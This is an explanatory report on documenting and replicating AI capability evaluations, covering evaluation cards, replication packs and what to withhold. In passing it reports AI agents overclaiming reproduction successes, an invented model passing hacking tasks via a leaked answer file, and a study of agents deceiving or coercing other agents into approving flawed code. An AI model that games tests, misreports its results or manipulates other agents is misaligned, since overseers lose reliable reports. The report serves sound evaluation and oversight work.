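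STREAM illustrates the score ranges with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which human novices score 60%. Helping with real laboratory work is much harder than the test, so a model that scores below 60% very probably can't do it. A higher score doesn't show that the model can, only that it needs further testing. The 50% rule in the invented cybersecurity evaluation also works in only one direction.

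Test construction, grading and scoring is the largest group, with nine criteria. The report gives the number of tasks and, if the evaluators used only part of a longer test, how they chose that part. It also describes the form of the answers, any unusual scoring, and how the answer key was written and checked. This group also covers changes to a published test. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. That made it harder and more realistic, but readers who don't know about the change might compare the score with results from the original.

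The other six criteria in this group depend on whether people or a model did the grading. If people did, the report covers their qualifications and recruitment, the grading process (including whether they knew if a model had written the answer), and how often they agreed. If a model did, the report names it and any modifications, describes its instructions, and states whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another model.

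The three criteria on elicitation cover the model version, the safeguards and the methods used to get the best performance. If the evaluators tested a different version from the one on sale, full credit requires an estimate of how the two versions' capabilities differ. A version without safeguards doesn't always show the model's upper limit. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests. Removing a model's refusals takes extra training, which can damage other skills. The developer in the invented example tested a variant without refusal training, so it can't assume that the product is no better at hacking.

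The report gives a summary statistic for performance, with its uncertainty and the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most useful figures in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can matter even when the average is reassuring. The remaining criterion is to include results under other important conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, or a statement that nobody tested any.

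Readers also need something to compare the score with. When there is a human baseline, the report describes the participants, their results, and the time, tools and rewards they had. When there isn't one, the report has to explain why and offer another reference point, such as an earlier model. But if each model is compared only with its predecessor, every step looks small while the absolute level keeps rising.

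The last group, on interpreting the results, can cover all of a model's tests at once. It asks for:

- the overall conclusion about risk, and how much each test contributed to it;
- the results that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the evaluators registered these in advance;
- a forecast of the model's performance over the next three to six months, or up to two years if its weights will be public;
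- how long the safety team had to consider the results before release;
- any notable uncertainty or disagreement about what they meant.

Most of this concerns the decision to release a model and belongs in the deployment-risk summary. The publication card needs only the second item, because a reader can't interpret 41.0% without the rule the developer applied to it.

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives. The invented evaluation has a fixed rule for grading and no human baseline, so 19 apply to it. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short of full credit on any criterion. They still award half-points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

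### Who ran the test, and on what terms

STREAM covers graders and human participants in detail but includes little about the people who ran the test. Audit Cards fill this gap with six features: the auditors' identity, the scope of the evaluation, its methods, the auditors' access and resources, the integrity of the process, and review. The checklist covers how the auditors were chosen, what they earned and whether a contract limited what they could publish. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state the assumptions and limitations behind them.

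Staufer and colleagues used this template to score 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal reporting and 2 for thorough reporting. The average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on scope (1.25) and methods (1.15), but poorly on access (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Only three gave any details about the selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details were usually about people hired for human comparisons. Practice may have improved since, but these are still the easiest fields for a developer to leave out, because a score doesn't look wrong without them.

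None of the 20 reports stated what would make its results obsolete. Filling in that field takes almost no effort. Without it, a reader who finds the old score a year later may not know that the developer has since trained the model further or given it new tools.

### The four signals of Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues' software takes results from the Every Eval Ever database, adds descriptions of benchmarks and models from other sources, and calculates four signals: reproducibility, completeness, provenance and comparability. Evaluators don't have to fill in another form. By 4 June 2026, the software covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organizations. English-language tests and the most capable models are overrepresented.

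The reproducibility signal warns that basic settings are missing. For ordinary tests, it checks only for the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agents, it also checks for the harness, the plan and the limits. The check is very lenient because it ignores random seeds and hardware, yet 48,698 of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric fail it, which is the 96.5% mentioned earlier.

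Evaluators may have published settings that are missing from the database, so the 96.5% figure is not the share who never published them. Many of the results come from leaderboards, and an evaluator may have given the temperature in a paper that the software didn't process. The plan and the limits are missing from 100% of the agent results. Some evaluators do publish such limits, as Kassis did, so the complete absence probably has something to do with the database. If the fields are recent additions to its format, older records could not contain them.

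Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained none. This supports their conclusion that developers document their own tests less well than outsiders do, although here too the database may omit some settings that were originally reported.

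Completeness is the share of 28 fields in a benchmark's documentation that have an entry, including the test's goals, scoring and known limitations. The median is 10.7%, or 3 fields. This figure needs even more care than the 96.5%, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching card in the database that supplies the descriptions, so the median benchmark has no card. For benchmarks with GPT-5 results, completeness was 93% where a card existed and 11% where it didn't. The median therefore mostly reflects how many cards people have generated so far, and is poor evidence about what the benchmarks' own papers contain.

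A well-documented benchmark doesn't guarantee well-documented results. The card for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, has 26 of the 28 fields, yet 98% of the benchmark's 5,079 results lack a basic setting.

The provenance signal shows whether a result comes from the developer or an outsider, according to the evaluators' own description, and lists risks associated with the benchmark. Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% have results from only one party, so almost every score lacks a second measurement to check it against. That party need not be the developer. For GPT-5, 186 of 213 results came from third parties. Results from the developer alone are most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%.

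The comparability signal appears when scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5%. This happened in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%) of scores from several organizations. Reuel and colleagues also report such a difference in only 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with reports from several parties, but that percentage has a different denominator. About 900 pairs, or 1.8% of the total, had reports from several parties, and 7.2% of those is about 65. Most of the 900 probably have no scores on the same metric that the software could compare. The higher figure is therefore the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes from a very small part of the database.

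A single cut-off for all tests also does not account for chance. If two teams each gave the invented model its 100 tasks once instead of five times, with identical settings, their scores would often differ by chance alone. With the chance variation estimated for the interval, the gap would exceed five percentage points in over a third of comparisons. Other differences are too large for chance to explain. For GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500, published scores range from 84.7% to 98.9%. For "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, one organization reported 20.9% and another 61.8%. That name covers models of several sizes, so the two organizations may not have tested the same one.

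### Two ways of reading the same record

The website presents the signals in two modes. Research mode lists each missing field and shows which settings differ when scores conflict. Summary mode, the default, gives the same information in plain sentences. A missing prompt template becomes "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Summary mode also has three fixed notes for each benchmark, covering what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is intended for.

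Summary mode exists because the policy staff whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear conclusions and had little time for technical details. People interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that evaluation reports assume technical readers and are more useful to other evaluators than to policymakers. A single page can't serve both groups equally well, so it makes sense to write the card for the reader with less time and send everyone else to the manifest and the bundle.

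### Objections to cards and checklists

The most serious objection is that a complete form can describe a bad test, as all the main proposals acknowledge. A report can meet STREAM's standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed. On an Audit Card, evaluators who explain why they had no review earn full marks for that item. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation.

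Documentation only partly helps outsiders find flaws, because a card reveals a flaw only if somebody looked for it or if the form makes it obvious that nobody did. Suppose the developer in the invented evaluation had never searched its transcripts. It could have filled in every field correctly and reported 44.0%, and no reader of the card could have discovered the leaked answer file. The card therefore needs a field for the checks that evaluators made on the transcripts. "None" would be a correct entry, and readers would learn from it that nobody had checked them.

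A more practical complaint is the work involved. Developers write model reports on tight commercial schedules, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a long checklist may be hard for small organizations. They suggest treating it as a flexible guide and adding the answers to existing reports. McCaslin and colleagues asked AI companies and outside evaluators for comments and wrote sample answers. They found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and their three-page template may even save time.

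Reuel and colleagues are more pessimistic about forms, which people have often ignored, and rely on software instead. But software can only collect what someone has published, so the field for a link to a registered plan was empty for every benchmark. How much work a card takes seems to depend mainly on what records the evaluator has already kept. An evaluator with a manifest and a bundle can copy most of the fields from them, while one without them has to spend hours reconstructing the details and may have to guess.

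Rigid templates can also encourage people to write for points. To prevent this, STREAM replaces vague questions, such as how a test was developed, with concrete ones, such as what experience the question writers had and whether anyone independent reviewed the answers. Five people also used a late draft to grade two real reports, and the team revised it after their comments. There is still a loophole because some criteria apply only "where applicable", for example to important differences between a test and real life. If a developer doesn't mention any such differences, a reviewer often can't tell whether there were none, so McCaslin and colleagues accept that the omission may not affect the grade.

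Evaluation Cards have no overall grades or rankings of completeness. This gives developers less to game, but it also makes it harder to see quickly which of them report badly. Anything missing from a fixed list also tends to go unnoticed. For example, the current version has no structured field for contamination, although leaked test questions are among the best-known threats to a benchmark. Reuel and colleagues plan to add one, and they let outsiders propose changes.

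These objections are good reasons not to turn a card into a score, but they don't justify publishing the percentage alone, which is just as easy to game and gives critics less information.

### A one-page card

A card for one evaluation can take something from each proposal. STREAM supplies the purpose of the test, the decision rule, the model version and the comparison. Audit Cards adds the evaluator's interests and the conditions that would make the result obsolete. Evaluation Cards puts a plain statement of the main caveat near the top. Dhar and colleagues propose a way to challenge the result, in which the developer names the team responsible for replying and publishes its deadlines.

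Here is the completed card for the invented evaluation. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the test measures | How often model-x can break into practice servers by exploiting deliberate security flaws |
| Why it matters | An attacker could use the same ability against real servers |
| Result | 41.0% of attempts succeeded (205 of 500). 95% interval for tasks of this kind: 34.1% to 47.9%. The model solved 71 of the 100 tasks at least once in five attempts. |
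| What the score does not show | The score does not show how the finished product responds to hacking requests, or whether the model could break into a real, defended network. |
| Decision rule | The capability threshold is ruled out if the upper end of the interval is below 50%. Result: ruled out. The developer set this rule before the run but did not register it with an outsider. |
| Other ways of counting | 35 attempts are open to dispute. Four other ways of counting them give scores of 42.3% to 44.1%. Under two of these, the threshold is not ruled out. |
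| Model and safeguards | model-x-0909 without refusal training, input and output filters off. The product will have all three safeguards. Difference in hacking ability between the two versions: not measured. |
| Tools and limits | Command line and Python, no internet. At most 2 million tokens, 200 steps, 3 hours and $40 per attempt. |
| Tasks and grading | 100 tasks, version 1.3, five attempts each. An attempt passes if it submits the correct secret string and obtained it by exploiting the flaw. |
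| Checks | Search of all 500 transcripts: 15 passes used a leaked answer file and 20 attempts crashed. All 35 count as failures. A person read 60 of the 260 other failures and found no missed solutions. |
| Comparison | No human baseline |
| Evaluator and interests | The developer's own staff. The developer wants to sell the model. |
| Out of date if | The developer trains the model further, or users get better tools or larger budgets |
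| Records and corrections | Run cyb-0914-a, 14–15 September 2026. Card version 1. Links to the manifest and bundle; address of the team that answers challenges. |

The headline is 41.0%, the result under the plan, rather than the grader's 44.0%, which includes 15 passes that the developer knows to be false. The card still has to include the other ways of counting, because two of them would reverse the conclusion. A reader who sees only "41.0%, threshold ruled out" would think the finding was much more secure than it is.

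For an attacker with several tries, the relevant figure is 71 tasks. The developer's rule uses the average over all attempts, which a reader may reasonably think is the wrong measure for a security risk. With both figures on the card, the reader can make that argument. The developer shouldn't see the results and then switch to whichever measure looks better, but it could change the rule for its next evaluation.

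The interval in the result row accounts for how the score might vary with a different set of similar tasks. The card omits the narrower interval for these exact 100 tasks because two intervals for one score would confuse most readers. Specialists can tell which interval is shown from the words "for tasks of this kind".

Writing the sentence about what the score doesn't show takes some judgement, because every test has dozens of limitations and a long list of them would be useless. The sentence is most useful when it prevents mistakes that readers are likely to make and that would affect a decision. For example, a customer might assume that 41.0% describes how the product behaves, and a journalist might write that the model can break into 41% of company networks. "Results may not generalise to all settings" would prevent neither mistake.

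The card's fields also make its gaps easy to see. It has no human baseline and doesn't explain why, although STREAM calls for an explanation. More seriously, the card doesn't explain why the limit is 50%, and without a comparison the reader can't tell whether professional hackers would solve 30% of these tasks or 90%. If the developer's safety framework justifies the limit, the card should link to the passage. If it doesn't, the threshold finding is weaker than the interval suggests, however carefully the developer calculated the interval.

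A sample task would also help readers, but it would take up half the page, so the card can link to one in the replication pack. If some entries have to be vaguer in the public version, the card should state that a fuller version exists.

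## The replication pack: recomputing, rescoring and rerunning

An outsider who doubts the 41.0% on the invented publication card can check the arithmetic in minutes or spend months testing the model on new tasks. A replication pack should start with the files for the quickest check and then add what each slower check requires. That way, people can still verify part of the result after the developer has retired the model.

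*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written advice, includes replication instructions. Readers install fixed versions of the software or use the supplied container recipe. They can then collect new answers from all 18 models or use the original answers in the pack. They score the answers with the rubric or use the two authors' scores. Finally, they run four scripts that rebuild the main tables. Readers who can't afford model calls can run the scripts on the supplied answers and scores.

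The table applies the same order to the invented evaluation. The costs are based on the assumptions that a grading model costs $1 per million tokens and that an expert needs two days to write and test a task.

| Check | Files | Instructions | Likely cost | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score | One row per attempt, exclusions, analysis code, library versions | One command and the numbers it should print | Minutes on a laptop | Missing rows, corrections made by hand |
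| Rescore the transcripts | Full transcripts, grader, its prompt and settings, human verdicts | How to run the original grader and how to replace it | Minutes with a fixed rule; up to $1,000 if a model reads everything | A retired grading model, a licence that forbids sharing transcripts |
| Rerun the tasks | Manifest, harness, scaffold, task files, container images | Setup, a test case, the counting rules | Up to $20,000 and most of a day | A retired or changed model, private tasks, live websites, price |
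| Repeat the study with new tasks or another model | Guide for task writers, sample tasks, selection rules | What counts as a task of the same kind | About 200 working days for 100 tasks, plus the cost of a run | A vague definition of the ability, too few experts |

### Recomputing and rescoring

Recomputing requires the results as well as the code. *mimeo* (2026), which tests whether instructions compiled from experts' public writing help AI agents, reports that every figure and table can be regenerated exactly from a fixed folder of results. The public release doesn't include that folder, so readers can't check this.

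Rescoring with the original grader tests whether the published verdicts follow from the transcripts, while using a different grader tests how much the result depends on the grader. *CARE-MH* (2026) tried to reproduce three mental-health benchmarks that use language models as graders. Two still had their original setup available, and rerunning them with the original GPT-4o grader gave results nearly identical to the published ones. The third could not be fully reproduced because the providers had withdrawn its graders. Newer generations of models shifted nearly all the metrics substantially, so a replacement grader would not have been equivalent.

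*JudgeArena* (2026) describes software that runs several well-known chatbot benchmarks with its own grading method, and warns that the resulting absolute scores aren't directly comparable with the published leaderboards. An outside team that has to replace a grader should therefore use the new one to score both the original transcripts and its own before comparing the two runs.

### What can stop a rerun

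A rerun depends on services that the evaluator usually doesn't control. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lacks an extra measurement for two of the methods it compares because the preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is no longer available. Its pack still contains scoring code for the saved plans, so readers can rescore them without the model. Hosted models can also change while keeping the same name, so *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (2025), which tests models with dialogue games, claims reproducibility for commercial models only as long as providers leave them unchanged.

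Live websites change too. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) avoids this by using copies of ten websites, where the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Each of its 1,800 tasks has a fixed seed that determines the user profiles, messages and other content. This makes the environment repeatable, but a score on the copies may not carry over to the real sites.

If a licence forbids passing on a dataset, the pack can include download instructions and a hash of the version used. The price of a rerun is harder to deal with, especially when nobody knows it in advance. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluations. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the four on older question-answering benchmarks. None of the eight gave the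 cost of the model calls or fully identified its container image by a content hash.

The harness can also spoil a rerun. The software behind *mimeo* skips any run that already has a result file, so that a long experiment can resume after a crash. If a public pack included the old results in that folder, the software would skip every run and return the old scores, and the outsider would report a perfect match. The instructions should tell people to start with an empty results folder.

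### A test case and a list of gaps

Before spending up to $20,000, the outside team needs to know that it has installed everything correctly. The invented pack includes three stored transcripts from the analysis bundle for this purpose: a legitimate solution, a pass that used the leaked answer file, and a crash. The grader should pass the first two, and the check for leaked answers should then reject the second. If the team gets any other result, it has a setup problem to fix first.

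The pack also has a sample task with a scripted solution. The script should pass in a new container, and a second script that does nothing should fail. Neither script calls a model, so the test is almost free. If the scripted solution fails, the practice server is probably broken, and a low score on that server would be weak evidence about the model. The sample task shouldn't be one of the 100, because its solution is public.

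The pack should also list what is missing and why. *M4Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with health records, releases scripts that rebuild all but one of its result tables. It names the exception and explains that some of that table's cells come from runs outside the released packages, so outsiders won't look for a bug when they can't rebuild it. *RoboSeed* (2026), which proposes a list of files for robotics evaluations, likewise asks each release to state how complete its evidence is. For the invented evaluation, the list would include the model's weights, which are missing because this variant has no refusal training, so outsiders can rerun the test only on the developer's server.

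### The Minimal Reproducible Evaluation Package

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, propose a common standard for such packs. Their preprint surveys world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action, and they intend the standard for evaluations of agents as well. The Minimal Reproducible Evaluation Package has five components:

- Version locking: the exact commits of the environment and the task set.
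- Trace logs: observations, actions and their results, in enough detail to replay an attempt and find out why it failed.
- Failure taxonomy: automatic sorting of failures into five types, such as small errors that accumulate over many steps.
- Tail statistics: intervals and the distribution of results, rather than a single average.
- Boundary condition mapping: a statement of which abilities the test covers, such as staying consistent over a long task or responding to a changed action.

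According to Chu and colleagues, tools already exist for the logs, version locking and statistics, but automatic failure sorting and the mapping need new infrastructure. Most packs don't offer these last two components. In the invented evaluation, a record of why attempts failed would have exposed the container crashes early.

As a minimum, though, the list has surprising omissions. The version-locking entry covers the environment and the tasks but not the model or the grader, so a pack could meet all five descriptions and still leave an outsider unsure which model to rerun. The list also omits analysis code. It is probably best treated as an addition to a manifest and an analysis bundle.

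### Two availability statements

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether one AI agent can persuade, deceive or coerce another, for example into approving a flawed piece of code. They released the code, environments and prompts, with instructions for reproducing the main results and rescoring the transcripts. The transcripts are available on request, under a licence that allows reuse with credit. The data for all the statistical analyses come from two tables, one with a row per run and one with a row per conversation.

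They also let outsiders estimate the cost of a rerun. Four of the five environments took 2,713 runs and 54,489 conversations, which used about 2.63 billion input tokens and 868 million output tokens, including reasoning. They don't give a price because prices change. At an assumed $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, rerunning these four would cost about $14,000. They say they read the fifth environment's totals from an internal tracker and didn't keep them.

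Kassis, whose study of professional instructions supplied many of the examples for the manifest, releases only the instructions. The harness, grading and analysis scripts, sampled questions, raw outputs and transcripts remain private. He states that readers can't regenerate or independently audit his estimates from the public files. In that statement, he gives no reason for withholding the rest.

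His private records seem to be in fairly good order. He has full transcripts for 412 of the 420 agent runs he kept, and an inventory with file hashes. Eight recovered files didn't match the stored results, so he kept them separate instead of using them to fill the gaps. He also regenerated his tables and figures locally, but rightly doesn't count this as independent replication. His results are unflattering to K-Dense, which wrote the instructions and with which he is affiliated, so there is less reason to suspect bias. That makes the estimates more believable, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes because the records are private.

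An outsider could recompute and rescore the results of Smith and colleagues even if every model they tested became unavailable. To check Kassis's study, an outsider would have to write a new harness and draw a new sample of questions. If the new estimates differed, the outsider would have no transcripts or item-level results to show why.

### How often people can reproduce published results

The largest recent studies cover machine-learning papers in general, and many of those papers' central claims are test scores. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to reproduce 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Before any agent started, they chose one result from each paper, taken from the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim. They also set a tolerance and a limit on computing. One target was an accuracy of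 79.42% on a set of satellite images.

The study sorted the papers by what the original researchers had released, then ran each of four agents once on every paper. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the logs and outputs, ignoring the agents' own claims of success.

| Released with the paper | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
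| Data only | 33 | 15% |

In total, the grader confirmed 73 of 400 attempts, or 18%. The agents claimed 128 successes, so a pack's user shouldn't rely on an agent's own report that a reproduction worked. One agent claimed 43 successes and had 10 confirmed, but another claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. The grader was also imperfect, with an F1 of 0.82 against human graders.

These rates are a poor guide to how many of the papers are wrong. No human tried to reproduce the same papers on the same machines, and the study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models as agents because of their cost. In 76 attempts, an agent ran the experiment faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent made a mistake in these cases or the result varies with the random seed and the hardware. The agents also gave up early, using an average of 29% of their computing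 budget in failed attempts.

Of the 73 successful attempts, 58 (79%) ran the original researchers' main script, compared with 160 of the 299 failed ones (54%). This doesn't prove that the scripts caused the success, but it is consistent with the case for supplying a single command. For seven papers, the released configuration or model card gave a setting that differed from the paper. An automatic comparison of the manifest with the published text would catch such differences. The cost was modest, at $12.21 per attempt and $66 per confirmed reproduction.

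A community challenge had higher success rates, but its criterion was easier. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports on 1,221 participants who used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judging confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every examined claim in 12% (266 papers). At least one claim was contradicted or disputed in 23%. Each paper received about three reports on average, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper.

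Older studies also have mixed results. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, a researcher reports trying to reproduce 255 papers and succeeding with 162 (64%). *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites a 2022 study of eight language-processing papers with open code and data, of which only 25% could be reproduced. Eight papers are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result suggests that open code and data may not be enough to make a paper reproducible.

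*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence of how much evaluation scores vary between reruns. It ran LiveMCPBench, a test of how agents use tools, 23 times with the same 95-task configuration. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much variation, two teams using identical settings would get scores at least 7.6 points apart about a third of the time.

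If chance affected each of the 95 tasks independently, run scores averaging 69.4% would have a standard deviation of at most √(0.694 × 0.306/95), or 4.7 points. The observed spread is slightly larger, so something such as a slow service may have affected many tasks in a run at once, though 23 runs are too few to be sure. The grader also adds variation within each task, because it writes new marking criteria every time.

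A ranking can be even less stable than the scores behind it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight open models by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt, then resampled the prompts many times. The worst model kept its place in 99% of the resamples, but the top two each kept theirs in 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. A replication could reasonably test whether the same model ranks last, but a swap between two middle models would not be a fair reason to call the study irreproducible.

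### Comparing two runs of the invented evaluation

Suppose an outside team gets access to the same variant of the invented model. It makes five attempts at each of the 100 tasks, applies the developer's counting rules and finds 235 legitimate solutions. Its score is 47.0%, six points above the developer's 41.0%. Both runs have a standard error of 3.5 points.

If the two teams publish only these figures, a reader has to treat the runs as independent samples. The standard error of the difference is then

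√(3.5² + 3.5²) = 4.9 points,

and the ratio of the difference to its standard error is 6.0/4.9, or 1.2. The usual convention requires a ratio of at least 1.96 before calling a difference real. Chance alone would produce a ratio of 1.2 or more in over a fifth of comparisons, so a reader would probably conclude that the two runs agree.

But that calculation allows for the possibility that one team had easier tasks, and both teams used the same ones. With results for each task, the analyst can subtract the developer's success rate from the outside team's. If the developer's run solved a task in two of five attempts and the outside run in three, the difference is 0.2. A hard task is hard in both runs, so its difficulty cancels out. In the invented data, the 100 differences have an average of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.24. The standard error is therefore

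0.24/√100 = 0.024, or 2.4 points,

and the ratio is 6.0/2.4, or 2.5. Chance would produce a ratio that large only about once in 80 comparisons. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.3 to 10.7 points. The per-task results are good evidence that the conditions of the two runs differed, and the published totals could not have shown this.

The spread of the differences also hints at the cause. Luck accounts for a variance of about 0.03 in each run's task averages, so luck alone would give the differences a standard deviation of √0.06, or about 0.24, which is what the teams observed. If the whole gain had come from a few tasks, for example because one practice server had been repaired, the spread would have been larger. The cause is more likely a change that helped a little on many tasks, such as a better scaffold or a higher token limit.

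The teams can narrow this down by rescoring each other's transcripts. If the scores don't change, the cause lies in the runs, and the next step is to compare the two manifests line by line.

The difference matters for the decision about the model. The interval around 47.0% extends to 53.9%, so under the developer's own rule the outside run doesn't rule out the threshold. A reader who saw only the two totals might have called the run a successful replication, even though it contradicts the original finding.

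### Setting the criterion for agreement

The two teams should agree on what counts as a match before the rerun starts, since each may prefer a different criterion once the score is known. "No significant difference" is a bad criterion, because a small, noisy rerun will nearly always meet it. A fixed cut-off, such as the 5% used in Evaluation Cards, doesn't account for how many attempts each team made.

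A better approach is to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and to require the whole interval for the difference to lie within it. For the invented evaluation, the teams could write down these rules:

- The recomputed score must match exactly.
- The original grader must return the same verdict on all 500 transcripts.
- The rerun agrees if the 95% interval for the matched difference lies between −8 and +8 points. It disagrees if that interval excludes zero. Otherwise the comparison is undecided.
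- The teams report separately whether both runs put the upper end of the score's interval below 50%.

With a standard error of 2.4 points, scores within about 3.3 points of each other would count as agreement, and scores more than 4.7 points apart would count as disagreement. The observed gap is 6.0 points, so it counts as disagreement.

The limit of 8 points is a compromise with the budget. The developer's interval ends at 47.9%, so an increase of only 2.1 points would reverse its conclusion. Confirming agreement within 2.1 points would take about 26 attempts per task in each run, even if the two scores were identical. At the cap of $40 per attempt, each run could cost $104,000. If nobody will pay for that, the teams should state beforehand that the rerun can detect a large error but can't confirm that the model is below the threshold.

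The calculation also assumes that luck on one task is independent of luck on the others. If a slow server can lower scores across a whole run, as may have happened with LiveMCPBench, the true uncertainty is larger than 2.4 points. The developer can check this by running the full evaluation two or three times on different days, and can include all the runs in the pack.

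## What to withhold and how outsiders can still check it

The developer in the invented example leaves the model's weights out of its replication pack. It may want to withhold much more, because its 100 tasks come with working solutions, its transcripts show an AI system breaking into servers, and its manifest describes machines on its internal network. ISED advises evaluators to be as open as possible by default and to decide deliberately what to leave out. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, members of the international measurement network consider it an open question what to share.

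### Testing the reasons for withholding

Some material would help an attacker. ISED's examples are questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks, and records of how testers got past a model's safeguards. A useful test is whether the material would let readers do something they can't already do with public sources. The developer could safely publish a task based on a textbook flaw, but not a transcript in which the model finds an unknown flaw in software that companies still use. The reason to withhold that transcript usually expires once the software's maker has fixed the flaw. McCaslin and colleagues also mention "attention hazards", where drawing attention to a possibility is itself dangerous. That reason deserves more suspicion, because a developer could stretch it to cover any alarming score.

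Test items can also end up in the training data of later models. ISED argues that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce this risk substantially, because a developer can use the published items to generate similar questions for training. This risk justifies withholding the tasks and solutions until evaluators retire the test, but it doesn't justify withholding the score or how people wrote the tasks.

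Personal data rarely justify withholding a whole transcript, because developers can replace names with consistent placeholders. The exception is a conversation whose content would identify the person anyway. To protect their own systems, developers may also remove passwords, server addresses and the exact activity that triggers an alarm, but the manifest can still record whether monitoring was on.

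Trade secrets are the hardest reason to test, because outsiders can't easily judge what the information is worth. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted much of the report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks. The second reason is serious, even though it suits the company, but it only supports keeping the details from other developers.

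That limit soon mattered when a House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying the information could accelerate other developers. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a case against publication doesn't rule out confidential disclosure, and asked for a confidential copy. He has a point, since White's letter doesn't argue that a confidential copy might leak, though every extra reader does add some risk of that.

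### What can stay public

When evaluators can't release a dataset, ISED recommends that they describe how they created and validated it, and provide enough metadata, and possibly synthetic examples, for readers to assess the results. STREAM's criteria on test construction cover much of this: the number and type of items, who wrote them, and who checked the answers. These details would not help an attacker. The table applies the idea to the invented evaluation.

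| Document | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Run manifest | Model version, settings, limits, number of tasks, hash of the task files, safeguards on or off | Server addresses, details of the filters |
| Analysis bundle | Plan, a row for each attempt with a neutral task number, stop reasons, verdicts, code | Transcripts, notes that describe a solution |
| Publication card | Every field | Nothing |
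| Replication pack | Harness, grader, guide for task writers, one synthetic task with its solution | The 100 tasks, their container images, the weights |
| Deployment-risk summary | Conclusion, decision rule, types of safeguard and their measured success | Ways past the safeguards, alarm settings |

Using only the public columns, an outsider could recompute the 41.0% and its interval and see how the 20 crashes were distributed across the tasks, but couldn't rescore the transcripts or confirm that the 15 false passes used a leaked file.

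A developer can write a synthetic example that makes the test look harder or more realistic than it is. McCaslin and colleagues show an alternative, which is to publish a real item with the dangerous parts blacked out. Their invented sample labels each gap with the kind of material it hides and sometimes its approximate length. It also places the question at the 54th percentile of difficulty. Readers learn how long and technical a good answer has to be without learning the answer.

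### Three audiences and marked redactions

ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, can get more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer may need the full details of any weakness to repair it, but an outside evaluator should be careful about also handing over the whole test, because the developer could train on it.

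This arrangement requires agreement on who counts as trusted. Anthropic decided that the parliamentary committee would not see the report, although such a committee looks like an oversight body. When the company chooses the recipients, "trusted" can come to mean only that the company trusts them.

Readers of the public version need to know where material is missing. A good redaction mark gives the type and length of the missing material, the reason for withholding it, who has read the full version, and when the decision will be reviewed. Here is an invented example: "Task 017, server description, about 300 words. Reason: shows a flaw in software still in use. Reader of the full text: National AI Institute, 21 September 2026. Next review: 1 March 2027."

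METR negotiated something similar for its work at Anthropic, according to its summary of the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was withheld but can't judge it themselves, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

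### Hashes and signatures

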